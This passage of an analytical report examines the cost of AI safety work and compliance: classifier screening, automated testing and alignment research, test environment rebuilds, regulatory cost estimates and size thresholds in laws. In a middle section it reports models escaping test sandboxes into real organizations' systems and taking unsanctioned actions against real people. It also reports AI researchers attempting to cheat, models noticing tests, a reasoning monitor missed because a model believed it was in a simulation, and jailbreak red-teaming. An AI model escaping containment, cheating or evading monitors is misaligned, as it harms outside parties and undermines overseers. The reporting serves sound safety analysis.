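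Screening brought the cost down again. If every query gets a check that costs *a*, and a share *p* of queries goes on to a more thorough check that costs *b*, the cost per query is *a* + *pb*. In the cascade, the small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and *p* is 0.10, so if *b* is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, makes *a* almost zero. With *p* at 0.055, the total drops to 0.055, about an eighth of the cascade's cost, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. They also estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

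Progress in AI also lowered costs. Moving the larger classifier to a newer small model and using better software made it three times cheaper before any screening.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Comparing that with the original 23.7 percent can mislead, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a more expensive model. The fall from 100 to 3.5 is the better measure because it compares the classifiers with each other, and it is still a 96 percent cut in about a year.

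Further cuts of this size will be hard. Because the first check already costs almost nothing, the cost depends on *p*, which rises when a developer adds more kinds of harm to the list or when more of its users work near a forbidden subject. Banning most of the subject outright would cost little to run, but users would lose answers they could otherwise get.

Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, brought stricter safeguards and false alarms when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Anthropic set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and it warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The production system had refused 0.05 percent of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two figures are not directly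 comparable, because the 5 percent is an upper limit, a session can hold many queries, and the newer safeguards cover more subjects. Anthropic reduced the false alarms, at least in biology, within two months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

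Another method improves with each new model, and the laboratory does not have to train a separate monitor. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have the model judge each conversation right after it replies. The model has already processed the conversation, so this adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Fable 5, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. However, the assessment runs at the main model's price. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a hypothetical 100-token assessment would cost half a cent, though Anthropic's own cost is presumably lower. Anthropic also uses self-assessment in addition to its other classifiers, so for now it adds to the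 total cost.

### Automated testing and alignment research

Developers are also automating work that took researchers' time. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an AI agent holds long conversations with a model, playing the users and simulating the tools the model calls, then scores what the model did. Anthropic wrote that a researcher could use it to test a hypothesis about a model's behavior "with only minutes of hands-on effort".

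A companion tool that writes whole test suites followed two months later. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents software that takes a description of a behavior, such as sabotage or flattery of a user's delusions, and invents scenarios that might provoke it. The software then acts out the scenarios with the model under test and scores the transcripts. The researchers conceived, refined and generated suites for four behaviors in a few days. They ran these on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behavior, or 19,200 conversations in total. The paper compares the effort with that of handmade tests only in general terms, saying that handmade tests take large amounts of researcher time.

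Gupta and colleagues checked whether the scores from these cheap tests were accurate. They labeled 40 transcripts by hand, and the best AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs (1 would mean that the two put every transcript in the same order). They also instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, and the tool distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. The tenth behavior was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to do about as much as the altered one. The method is suited to matters of judgment, such as flattery or bias. It is much less suitable for checking whether a difficult proof is correct or code works, and tests of dangerous abilities often require such checks.

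Fixing a model's faults may be getting cheaper too. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not been through most of the company's usual alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap between the early model's scores and perfect ones, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this approach roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

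Claude also scored higher than 28 safety researchers who had up to eight hours each to devise methods. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, and six experienced researchers closed 20 percent. This comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers could not test their ideas and try again, whereas Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run. Part of Claude's lead therefore comes from having many more attempts, though cheap attempts are also what makes automation attractive.

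A smaller result may matter more for whether one model's safety work carries over to the next. The methods that Claude found on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so developers seem to need to do this work only once, at least over a modest range of sizes. Anthropic did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of building a frontier model, and benchmarks can miss rare failures. The AI researchers also needed supervision. A second model read about 1,600 of their transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4 percent. Human researchers rarely need checking on this scale, so it adds a new cost.

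### Automated compliance

Developers also have to satisfy regulators, and much of that work is done on computers. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by O'Keefe and Frazier, argues that AI agents will take over a growing share of it. Agents could run evaluations, attack models to find flaws, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law, train employees and correspond with regulators. If the rules stayed the same, the cost of complying with them would fall as AI improved. O'Keefe and Frazier agree on this although they place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI.

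The danger is that lawmakers impose an expensive rule now because they expect it to become cheap later. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until software can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a ban on exporting a model's weights without permission if the model cost more than $10 million in compute to train and would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test for such models existed. The test could wrongly flag at most 1 percent of harmless models and miss at most 1 percent of dangerous ones. It would also have to summarize its analysis for human review and be available to every covered firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.

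A trigger limits how much any firm pays for compliance, so unlike a size threshold, which only limits who pays, it would help a startup that had just grown large enough for the law to cover it. Testing by human experts could be prohibitively expensive for such a firm, while $10,000 would be negligible.

The plan's weakness is the condition that starts the clock. If a test has a true miss rate of *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* dangerous models is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 percent, officials would need to see the test catch about 300 known dangerous models in a row. Nobody has 300 such models, unless fine-tuned variants of a few count separately. The 1 percent allowance for false alarms is also looser than it sounds. If one model in a hundred were dangerous, a test with both error rates at 1 percent would flag as many harmless models as dangerous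 ones, and experts would have to sort them out by hand.

O'Keefe and Frazier recognize that triggers would be hard to design, and that a rule might start too late if models developed dangerous abilities before tools existed to test for them. Legislators who worry more about catastrophe than about cost have reason to reject triggers, but those who fear that early rules will entrench the largest companies would find them attractive.

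The forecast also excludes several kinds of work. Software agents cannot guard a data center, so physical security stays expensive. Some tasks need people by definition, such as red-teaming in which humans write the attacks, or training on human feedback. If a law made developers hold back a model's weights for six months while society adapted, better software would not shorten the wait. The wait would cost more as progress sped up, because rivals could release more models in the meantime.

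The exemptions are few but important, because when machines do the routine work for almost nothing, most of what remains is human work and delay. More capable models may require more of both.

### Tests that wear out

Besides becoming too easy, tests can become less useful over time because their questions leak into training data. Models may also start to notice when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Gupta and colleagues saw recurring signs of such awareness in only four of the 16 models they tested, all recent at the time: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and xAI's Grok 4.

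Automated tools need upkeep for the same reason. Three months after Petri's release, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and changes to make the conversations more realistic. Anthropic later released an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in actual use. Keeping a tool current can take a team months, even if running it takes minutes. This upkeep is a fixed cost, since one update serves every model tested with the tool, but it recurs with each generation of models.

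Longer tasks raise the cost of every run. A model can answer a thousand multiple-choice questions very quickly, but Anthropic says a single run in its hacking tests that went wrong lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A developer needs many runs because a model may succeed at a hard task only occasionally, and a hundred runs of 20 hours each would use 2,000 hours of an agent's time. A person or an automated system then has to read what the agent did, because the final answer alone does not show whether the agent cheated or left the test.

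Stronger safeguards also take longer to test. As in the arithmetic for dangerous models, testers need about three times the average number of attempts per flaw to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That is about 160,000 attempts for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers and about 590,000 for the production system. The actual testing took 1,736 hours for 198,000 attempts, and at that pace 590,000 would take around 5,200 hours. These totals only indicate the rough scale, because attackers learn from failure and their attempts are therefore not independent.

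The hours individual testers reported are less regular. They found four universal jailbreaks in the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours each, and one in the exchange classifier after 100 hours. But serious flaws that fell short of a full jailbreak took an average of 33 hours to find in the cascade, and the only such flaw found in the production system took 30. Expert testers outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks in the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that wants to test its defenses against the best attackers therefore has to hire better testers as well as more of them.

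### Rebuilding test environments

In the summer of 2026 several organizations learned that their test environments were no longer adequate for the models they tested. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems during a test, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had entered real organizations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

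In a separate incident, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the institute changed its evaluation procedures as a result.

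These were partly ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented its four incidents. But a weaker model with accidental internet access would probably have done little with it. As models get better at hacking, a setup error that once had no consequences becomes a security breach. In OpenAI's case, the models found and used an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment, so correct settings alone would not have been enough.

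Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the fullest account of the repairs. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It moved the riskiest tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that monitors for escape attempts in real time. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for several weeks. Some of these environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

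Most of this construction is a fixed cost that later models will share, but the new routine is a recurring cost. Anthropic asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation and have the model try to break out under close human supervision. They must also confirm that each exercise has a solution, state its limits in the instructions and monitor every run. The breakout attempt has to be repeated for each model, because an environment that contained the last one may not contain one that is better at hacking. OpenAI says its plan after its own incident similarly includes regular automated security testing and more monitoring.

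Investigating what went wrong also cost money. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours, or more than 700 working years, to read them. When checking gets cheaper, companies often do more of it. Automation made this search possible, but it did not reduce Anthropic's spending, because the company would never have attempted the search without it.

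Automated checks have also failed in ways that require human work again. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, one type of monitor missed the most serious of them. That monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees as well as transcripts. It has also added tests modeled on the incidents, which its earlier tests did not cover.

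Some of the expense began before any of this became public. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its reviewers could check them, and flaws in those environments can teach a model to cheat. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system, flagging more than 10 percent of the environments for repair. The cost of checking environments grows with the amount of training, so a company can face it without releasing anything. In a separate security effort that started the same month, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. If those engineers stayed for two months, the effort took 25 years of work from them alone, although part of that work would have benefited the business anyway.

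### Total cost, cost per model and share of budget

Whether safety costs are falling depends on how they are measured. In the same year, a developer's safety spending can rise in total but fall per model and as a share of its budget. The next table shows two invented developers.

| | Large, year 1 | Large, year 2 | Small, year 1 | Small, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety cost | $60 million | $150 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
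| Models released | 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety cost per model | $20 million | $15 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Total budget | $1 billion | $4 billion | $10 million | $6 million |
| Safety as a share of budget | 6% | 3.75% | 20% | 25% |

The large developer could rightly complain that its safety costs had more than doubled, and a critic could rightly answer that safety's share of its spending had fallen. The small developer has become more efficient, but safety now takes a larger share of its budget because the budget fell faster than its safety costs.

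The classifier figures cover only the cost per query, so Anthropic would spend more in total on the new classifiers than on the old ones if its traffic grew more than 29-fold. Leike's estimate for InstructGPT is a share of a single model's development cost, which falls as the development budget grows even if safety work becomes no more efficient. The 2026 repairs raised total spending, but how much they add per model depends on how many models use the new environments before those also need replacing.

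Safety's share of compute spending is especially hard to interpret when a frontier developer is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the company could triple its spending on safety compute every year and still see safety's share fall by a quarter annually. A startup with a flat budget will see its safety burden fall only if the safety work itself becomes cheaper.

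## How the burden changes with a developer's size

Large developers have a lower safety burden than small ones in the same year because their budgets are larger, just as one laboratory's burden falls over time as its budget grows.

For one model,

burden = (*F*/*n* + *R* + *vQ*) / *B*.

*F* is the fixed cost, *n* the number of releases that share it, *R* the per-release cost, *v* the cost per use and *Q* the number of uses of this model. *B* is everything the developer spends on the model, including safety work and the computing used to answer users.

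A developer's size affects the result through *n* and *B*. Arguments about economies of scale usually concern *n*, but *B* often matters more in practice.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They leave out the cost of use and assume that every developer needs the same tests for each release.

| | Laboratory | Startup | Startup with borrowed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | €10 million | €10 million | €1 million |
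| Releases sharing it | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Per-release cost | €2 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| Safety cost per model | €4 million | €12 million | €3 million |
| Total spending per model | €1 billion | €20 million | €20 million |
| Safety burden | 0.4% | 60% | 15% |

The startup's burden is 150 times the laboratory's. The laboratory shares the fixed cost among five releases, so it pays €4 million per model while the startup pays €12 million. That accounts for a factor of three, and the difference in budgets accounts for the remaining factor of fifty.

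Borrowing tools therefore lowers the startup's burden a lot, but not to the laboratory's level. Even with free tools, the startup would still spend €2 million on testing and reporting. That is 10 percent of its budget, 25 times the laboratory's share of 0.4 percent. To match that share, the startup would have to do all its safety work for €80,000.

A startup could hardly accept a 60 percent burden, which would leave it €8 million to build the model. It would probably skip some of the safety work or drop the project, so figures on what small developers actually spend likely understate what the full work would cost them.

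Assuming that *R* is the same for every developer overstates the startup's burden, because weaker models need less testing. If *R* rose in proportion to *B*, the per-release burden would be the same at every size.

### Costs that grow with use

Safety costs that grow with use take up roughly the same share of the budget for large and small developers. Suppose that monitoring adds 5 percent to the cost of answering queries, and that both developers spend 40 percent of their budgets on answering queries. The laboratory then pays €20 million for monitoring on its €1 billion model, and the startup pays €400,000 on its €20 million model, which is 2 percent of the budget in both cases. For the laboratory, this is five times the burden from all its other safety work, so a developer with many users may care much more about cheap classifiers than about cheap evaluations.

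The same monitoring would be a smaller burden for a startup with few users. If it spent only a tenth of its budget on answering queries, monitoring would add half a percent to that budget.

The type of classifier can reverse that advantage. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. At that rate, a model that uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token needs about 54 billion operations, and the classifier adds about 15 percent to that. It would add only about 1.5 percent to a model ten times larger. A startup that serves a small model therefore needs proportionally more computation for the same classifier, unless it can use a probe.

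### The Future Society's estimate

The published estimate closest to this formula is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, released in December 2023, just before the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which it chose because it was the strictest version under consideration. The EU adopted a milder law, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It was also a projection, based on salaries, expert interviews and the price of similar checks on cars and medical devices.

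The largest item is internal evaluation. The Future Society assumed that evaluating a model of 10^24 FLOP would take five extra full-time staff three months, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. The staff were three legal and operations officers at €200,000 a year and two specialist testers at about €425,000.

An outside evaluation costs about €92,000 for an ordinary model and €216,000 for a cutting-edge one, which takes three months to evaluate instead of one. The Future Society also allowed for failures, assuming a 10 percent chance that a 10^24 model would need a second evaluation and a 90 percent chance that a 10^26 model would.

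The Future Society estimated the combined cost of technical documentation and a quality management system at €360,000. A quality management system is a set of written procedures that a company uses to check its own work.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality system | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
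| **Total compliance** | **€824,000** | **€981,000** | **€1.41 million** |
| Hardware and energy | €19.3 million | €193 million | €1.95 billion |
| Developer's own staff | €41.4 million | €41.4 million | €41.4 million |
| **Total investment** | **€60.7 million** | **€234 million** | **€1.99 billion** |
| Burden | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The percentages are compliance costs as a share of investment plus compliance costs. From the smallest model to the largest, the compliance cost rises about 1.7 times while investment rises about 33 times, so the burden falls by a factor of 19. If the compliance cost rose smoothly with investment, each tenfold rise in investment would raise it by about 43 percent.

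The Future Society assumed that two of the costs in the table are the same for models of every size. The first is €360,000 for documentation and the quality system, which is 44 percent of the compliance cost of the smallest model and 25 percent for the largest, so this assumption accounts for part of the fall in burden. The second is staff costs, set at half of what OpenAI reported spending on staff in 2022. This assumption makes the fall in burden smaller, because it raises the investment in small models proportionally more. Staff costs are 68 percent of the investment in the 10^24 model. A developer with a quarter of those staff costs would invest less than €30 million, and its burden would be 2.7 percent, twice the published figure.

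The estimated burden also depends on how hardware is counted. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, arguing that the capital needed to buy them holds developers back. But a laboratory can use its chips for years after one training run. If the run used a tenth of their working life and the estimate counted only that tenth of the price, the burden would be 1.9 percent at 10^24 and about 0.6 percent at 10^26. The smaller developer's burden would still be larger, but by a factor of about three instead of 19.

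The analysis also counts the full cost of the quality system, about €330,000 of the €360,000, against every model, although a company would mostly set it up once. If five 10^24 models shared it, the burden on each would fall from 1.34 to about 0.9 percent.

The Future Society's estimates do not cover models below 10^24 FLOP, although the draft article applied to foundation models of any size, including free and open-source ones. For a startup that spends €5 million on a model, the same €824,000 would be about 14 percent of the total. A smaller model might need less testing, but this would not lower the share much. Extending the rule on evaluation time to a model with a tenth of the compute gives a cost of about €733,000, still 13 percent of the total, because €360,000 of that cost is fixed.

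The Future Society, which favored binding rules, described the costs as negligible and recommended stricter requirements for models of 10^24 FLOP than the negotiators were considering. Most of its assumptions may overstate the cost of compliance. For example, it used San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones. However, it counted only the work that Article 28b would add for companies that already did red-teaming and fine-tuned their models to filter harmful speech. The six companies it listed above 10^24 FLOP, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, could plausibly fit that description. A new developer would have to pay for those existing practices too, so 14 percent is probably too low for a startup starting from nothing.

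### Newer estimates for model developers

Officials have published much less about what current rules cost the companies that train models. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), written to support amendments to the AI Act, states that there are "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, because most of the Act had not yet taken effect. The figures it does give are for AI applications. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which other companies build products on, gives no cost estimate either. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, the code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

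Opponents have tried to fill the gap with their own estimates. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours each rule would take. He compared their answers with official estimates.

One of these rules applied to model developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, had proposed quarterly reports from companies with the most advanced models or the largest computing clusters. It estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for all respondents and expected between zero and 15 respondents. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours each. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

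Rinehart concluded that officials may systematically underestimate costs, but this rule is weak evidence for that because the official figure is within the chatbots' range. Dividing the official total by 15 companies also gives the lowest possible figure per company. If only five companies had to report, the total would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer.

Neither side measured the hours that compliance takes, and a chatbot's answer may mostly reflect what people have written about other regulations. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a gut check. The official method is not much better. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

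*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used a similar method on the June 2025 draft of the state's RAISE Act. New York has since enacted a version that takes effect in January 2027. The draft required frontier developers to test models, hire outside auditors, report incidents and keep records for five years. The chatbots estimated that this would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee, and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The drop suggests that much of the work is setting up procedures, which is a fixed cost.

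Rinehart did not convert these hours into a share of training cost. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in an official California study that Rinehart also used, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. The draft applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the burden would be at most 0.1 to 0.3 percent of training cost. That is within the range that The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, had calculated for a different law. Estimates from an opponent and a supporter of regulation thus imply similar burdens for large developers. Without the threshold, the same hours would be 2 to 5 percent of the cost of a $5 million model.

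The hours leave out auditors' fees and the computing needed for tests, so the true cost would be higher for developers of every size. Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the Bureau of Industry and Security that 5,000 hours was far too low. One executive estimated that the bureau's proposal would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year, but that executive runs a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency and has no obvious knowledge of frontier AI development.

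The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, published a newer criticism of the EU rules in September 2026. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the Act's compliance costs because they supply most of the models and many of the high-risk systems that Europeans use. The article gives no figure for those costs. It counts possible fines among them, which can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for the most serious violations.

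A fine is a different kind of cost, because a company that follows the rules never pays it. The threat of fines weighs most, relative to the AI business, on large companies that earn most of their money elsewhere. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year and projected $13 billion a year from AI. A fine of 7 percent of total revenue would be $19.7 billion, more than its projected AI revenue, while a startup that sells only AI would lose 7 percent of its AI revenue. The threat may well lead large companies to spend more on lawyers, but Nagrath does not estimate that spending.

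### Estimates for high-risk applications

People debating the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, health care and law enforcement, cite much larger burdens. A company can fall under these rules without training a model, so the cost of complying with them is poor evidence of what it costs to test one.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act vary widely. The European Commission put the maximum at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for outside verification in some cases. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an argument for loosening the rules, gives €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year for a 50-person company that makes an AI tool for a regulated industry. Germany's Federal Statistical Office, cited in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*,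 estimated roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year.

Much of the disagreement is over whether to include the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an early round of this dispute. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation had published a high estimate that included such a system, which he said would cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left it out, saying that most companies that make AI systems already have one and that including it would be misleading.

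Each position is reasonable for a different kind of company. At The Future Society's figure of €330,000 for the system, a firm that already has one pays only the Commission's €10,000, while a firm without one pays €340,000. The established company pays one thirty-fourth as much, even before the costs are compared with each firm's budget. The official estimate was therefore low partly because officials based it on an established company.

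Compliance can add little work for a company that already follows similar rules but require new staff at a startup. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed people from 15 companies and civil society groups. The German online bank N26 reported that one part of the AI Act overlapped about 90 percent with risk rules that banks already follow. The head of Zana Technologies, a smaller health care company, said that a startup working on high-risk devices has to hire a regulatory officer on its first day. The sample was small, and the researchers did not add up costs.

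The hourly cost of compliance work also differs with a company's size. California's rules on automated decisions and personal data processing require businesses to assess risks. The state's economists estimated that a first risk assessment would take 120 hours at a blended wage of $56.40, or $6,768. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would hire outside specialists. At $148 an hour, the market rate for cybersecurity consultants, the same work costs $17,760, so a small firm with no staff to do it pays 2.6 times as much. The chatbots' estimates of the hours also differed from the state's, with 400 to 580 for the first year from Claude and Grok and 90 to 250 from ChatGPT.

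In a more ambitious chatbot estimate, AEI (2025) used four models to put the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. The bill's broad definitions would have covered many ordinary business tools, so the estimate reflects the cost of regulating software users in general.

Some surveys count delay as a cost of regulation. *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, by ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, reports that regulation-related delays cost firms in the EU and UK an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year. The delays included late access to other companies' frontier models. These losses are real if the firms estimated them correctly, but they are not spending on safety.

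In its figures for simplifying the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about 34 percent more without technical standards to follow. The estimate came from a survey in which 20 percent of respondents expected an increase of over 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. The 34 percent matches an average that uses 80 percent for the top group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for those who gave no figure. Leaving out that last group would raise the average to about 57 percent. The whole survey had only 44 responses, so neither estimate is very reliable.

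The Commission also expected simpler paperwork to save small mid-caps, companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, about €2,000 per high-risk system. The 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, extends several measures for smaller firms to these companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the Commission's wider proposed package overly simplistic and one-sided. A saving of €2,000 is tiny compared with the cost of a new quality system, so it would hardly change the burden on a company that has to build one.

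A single overhead rate, such as the 17 percent that Fortune quotes, is nearly useless because the burden varies so much between developers. In The Future Society's analysis, it varies 19-fold among developers that all spend more than €60 million on a model.

### Revenue, training cost or total spending

Some estimates divide safety costs by revenue, others by training cost or total spending. The choice can change which developer appears to carry the heaviest burden, as these invented annual figures show.

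| | Diversified technology company | AI laboratory | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cost | €60 million | €150 million | €1 million |
| Training cost | €300 million | €1.5 billion | €8 million |
| Total AI spending | €6 billion | €5 billion | €20 million |
| Revenue | €200 billion | €3 billion | €40 million |
| Safety as a share of training cost | **20%** | 10% | 12.5% |
| Safety as a share of AI spending | 1% | 3% | **5%** |
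| Safety as a share of revenue | 0.03% | **5%** | 2.5% |

Each company has the heaviest burden on one of the measures. The size of a single company's burden also depends on the measure. Anthropic's safety compute, roughly guessed at $200 million a quarter, is 6 percent of its assumed research compute, about 2 percent of its spending on all compute and infrastructure, and a little over 1 percent of its revenue.

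Revenue is the right measure of whether a company can keep paying its bills, but it cannot be used for a startup that has not sold anything yet. It also makes a laboratory that relies on investors' money look more burdened than an equally active one with paying customers.

Training cost is easier to connect to a particular model, but developers and researchers calculate it in different ways. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run from hardware wear and energy use. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gave figures about twice as high on average, which would halve the calculated burden. For a few models, they also counted experiments and research staff. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs, so leaving them out would multiply the burden by 1.4 to 2.

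The hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the cost of testing stayed flat, it would fall by more than half each year as a share of the final training run's cost at the frontier.

Compliance looks like a heavier burden when a developer's reported costs are incomplete. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. If that were the full cost, an $824,000 compliance bill would be about 12 percent of the combined total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that DeepSeek left out other work, such as training a stronger model that it used to teach V3. If the full cost were ten times higher, a figure chosen only for illustration, the share would be 1.4 percent.

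Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the technical costs of a project but let developers exclude work that only reduces risks to society. Otherwise a company could cross a size threshold and face extra rules because it tested its model more thoroughly. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it greatly increases the measured burden on a small developer. The startup in the worked example spends €12 million of its €20 million on safety, so its burden rises from 60 percent of the total to 150 percent of the remaining €8 million, while the laboratory's stays at 0.4 percent.

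HKS Student Review instead divides compliance costs by research and development costs. At PerceptIn, the writers' own autonomous driving company, compliance averaged $344,000 per project and research and development averaged $150,000, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Compliance made up 70 percent of the two combined. One project in Japan spent $500,000 on promotion, preparation and marketing, which the company counts as compliance because it helped persuade the government to allow the vehicles.

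Total spending on the model, the denominator in the formula, avoids some of these problems because it includes staff and the cost of serving users. It can still be misleading when a developer finds a cheaper way to build. Suppose the startup with borrowed tools built on a free open-weight model and cut its total spending from €20 million to €5 million, while its safety work still cost €3 million. Its burden would rise from 15 to 60 percent, although it had saved €15 million.

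## Which developers safety laws cover

Lawmakers face the same choice of measure when they decide which developers to regulate. Recent laws set size thresholds in training compute, revenue or both, and spare developers below them the most expensive duties. A threshold relieves companies with small budgets of the fixed cost of safety work but does not lower it for larger companies, which can spread it. This works only if the threshold falls between the two groups and the duties below it are light.

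### State and European thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets two thresholds. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold after its main training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

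A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

A frontier developer with less revenue has lighter duties. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses, and must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or silence employees who warn of it. The law's fines for breaking the publication and reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A company that trains no model with more than 10^26 FLOP has no duties under the law.

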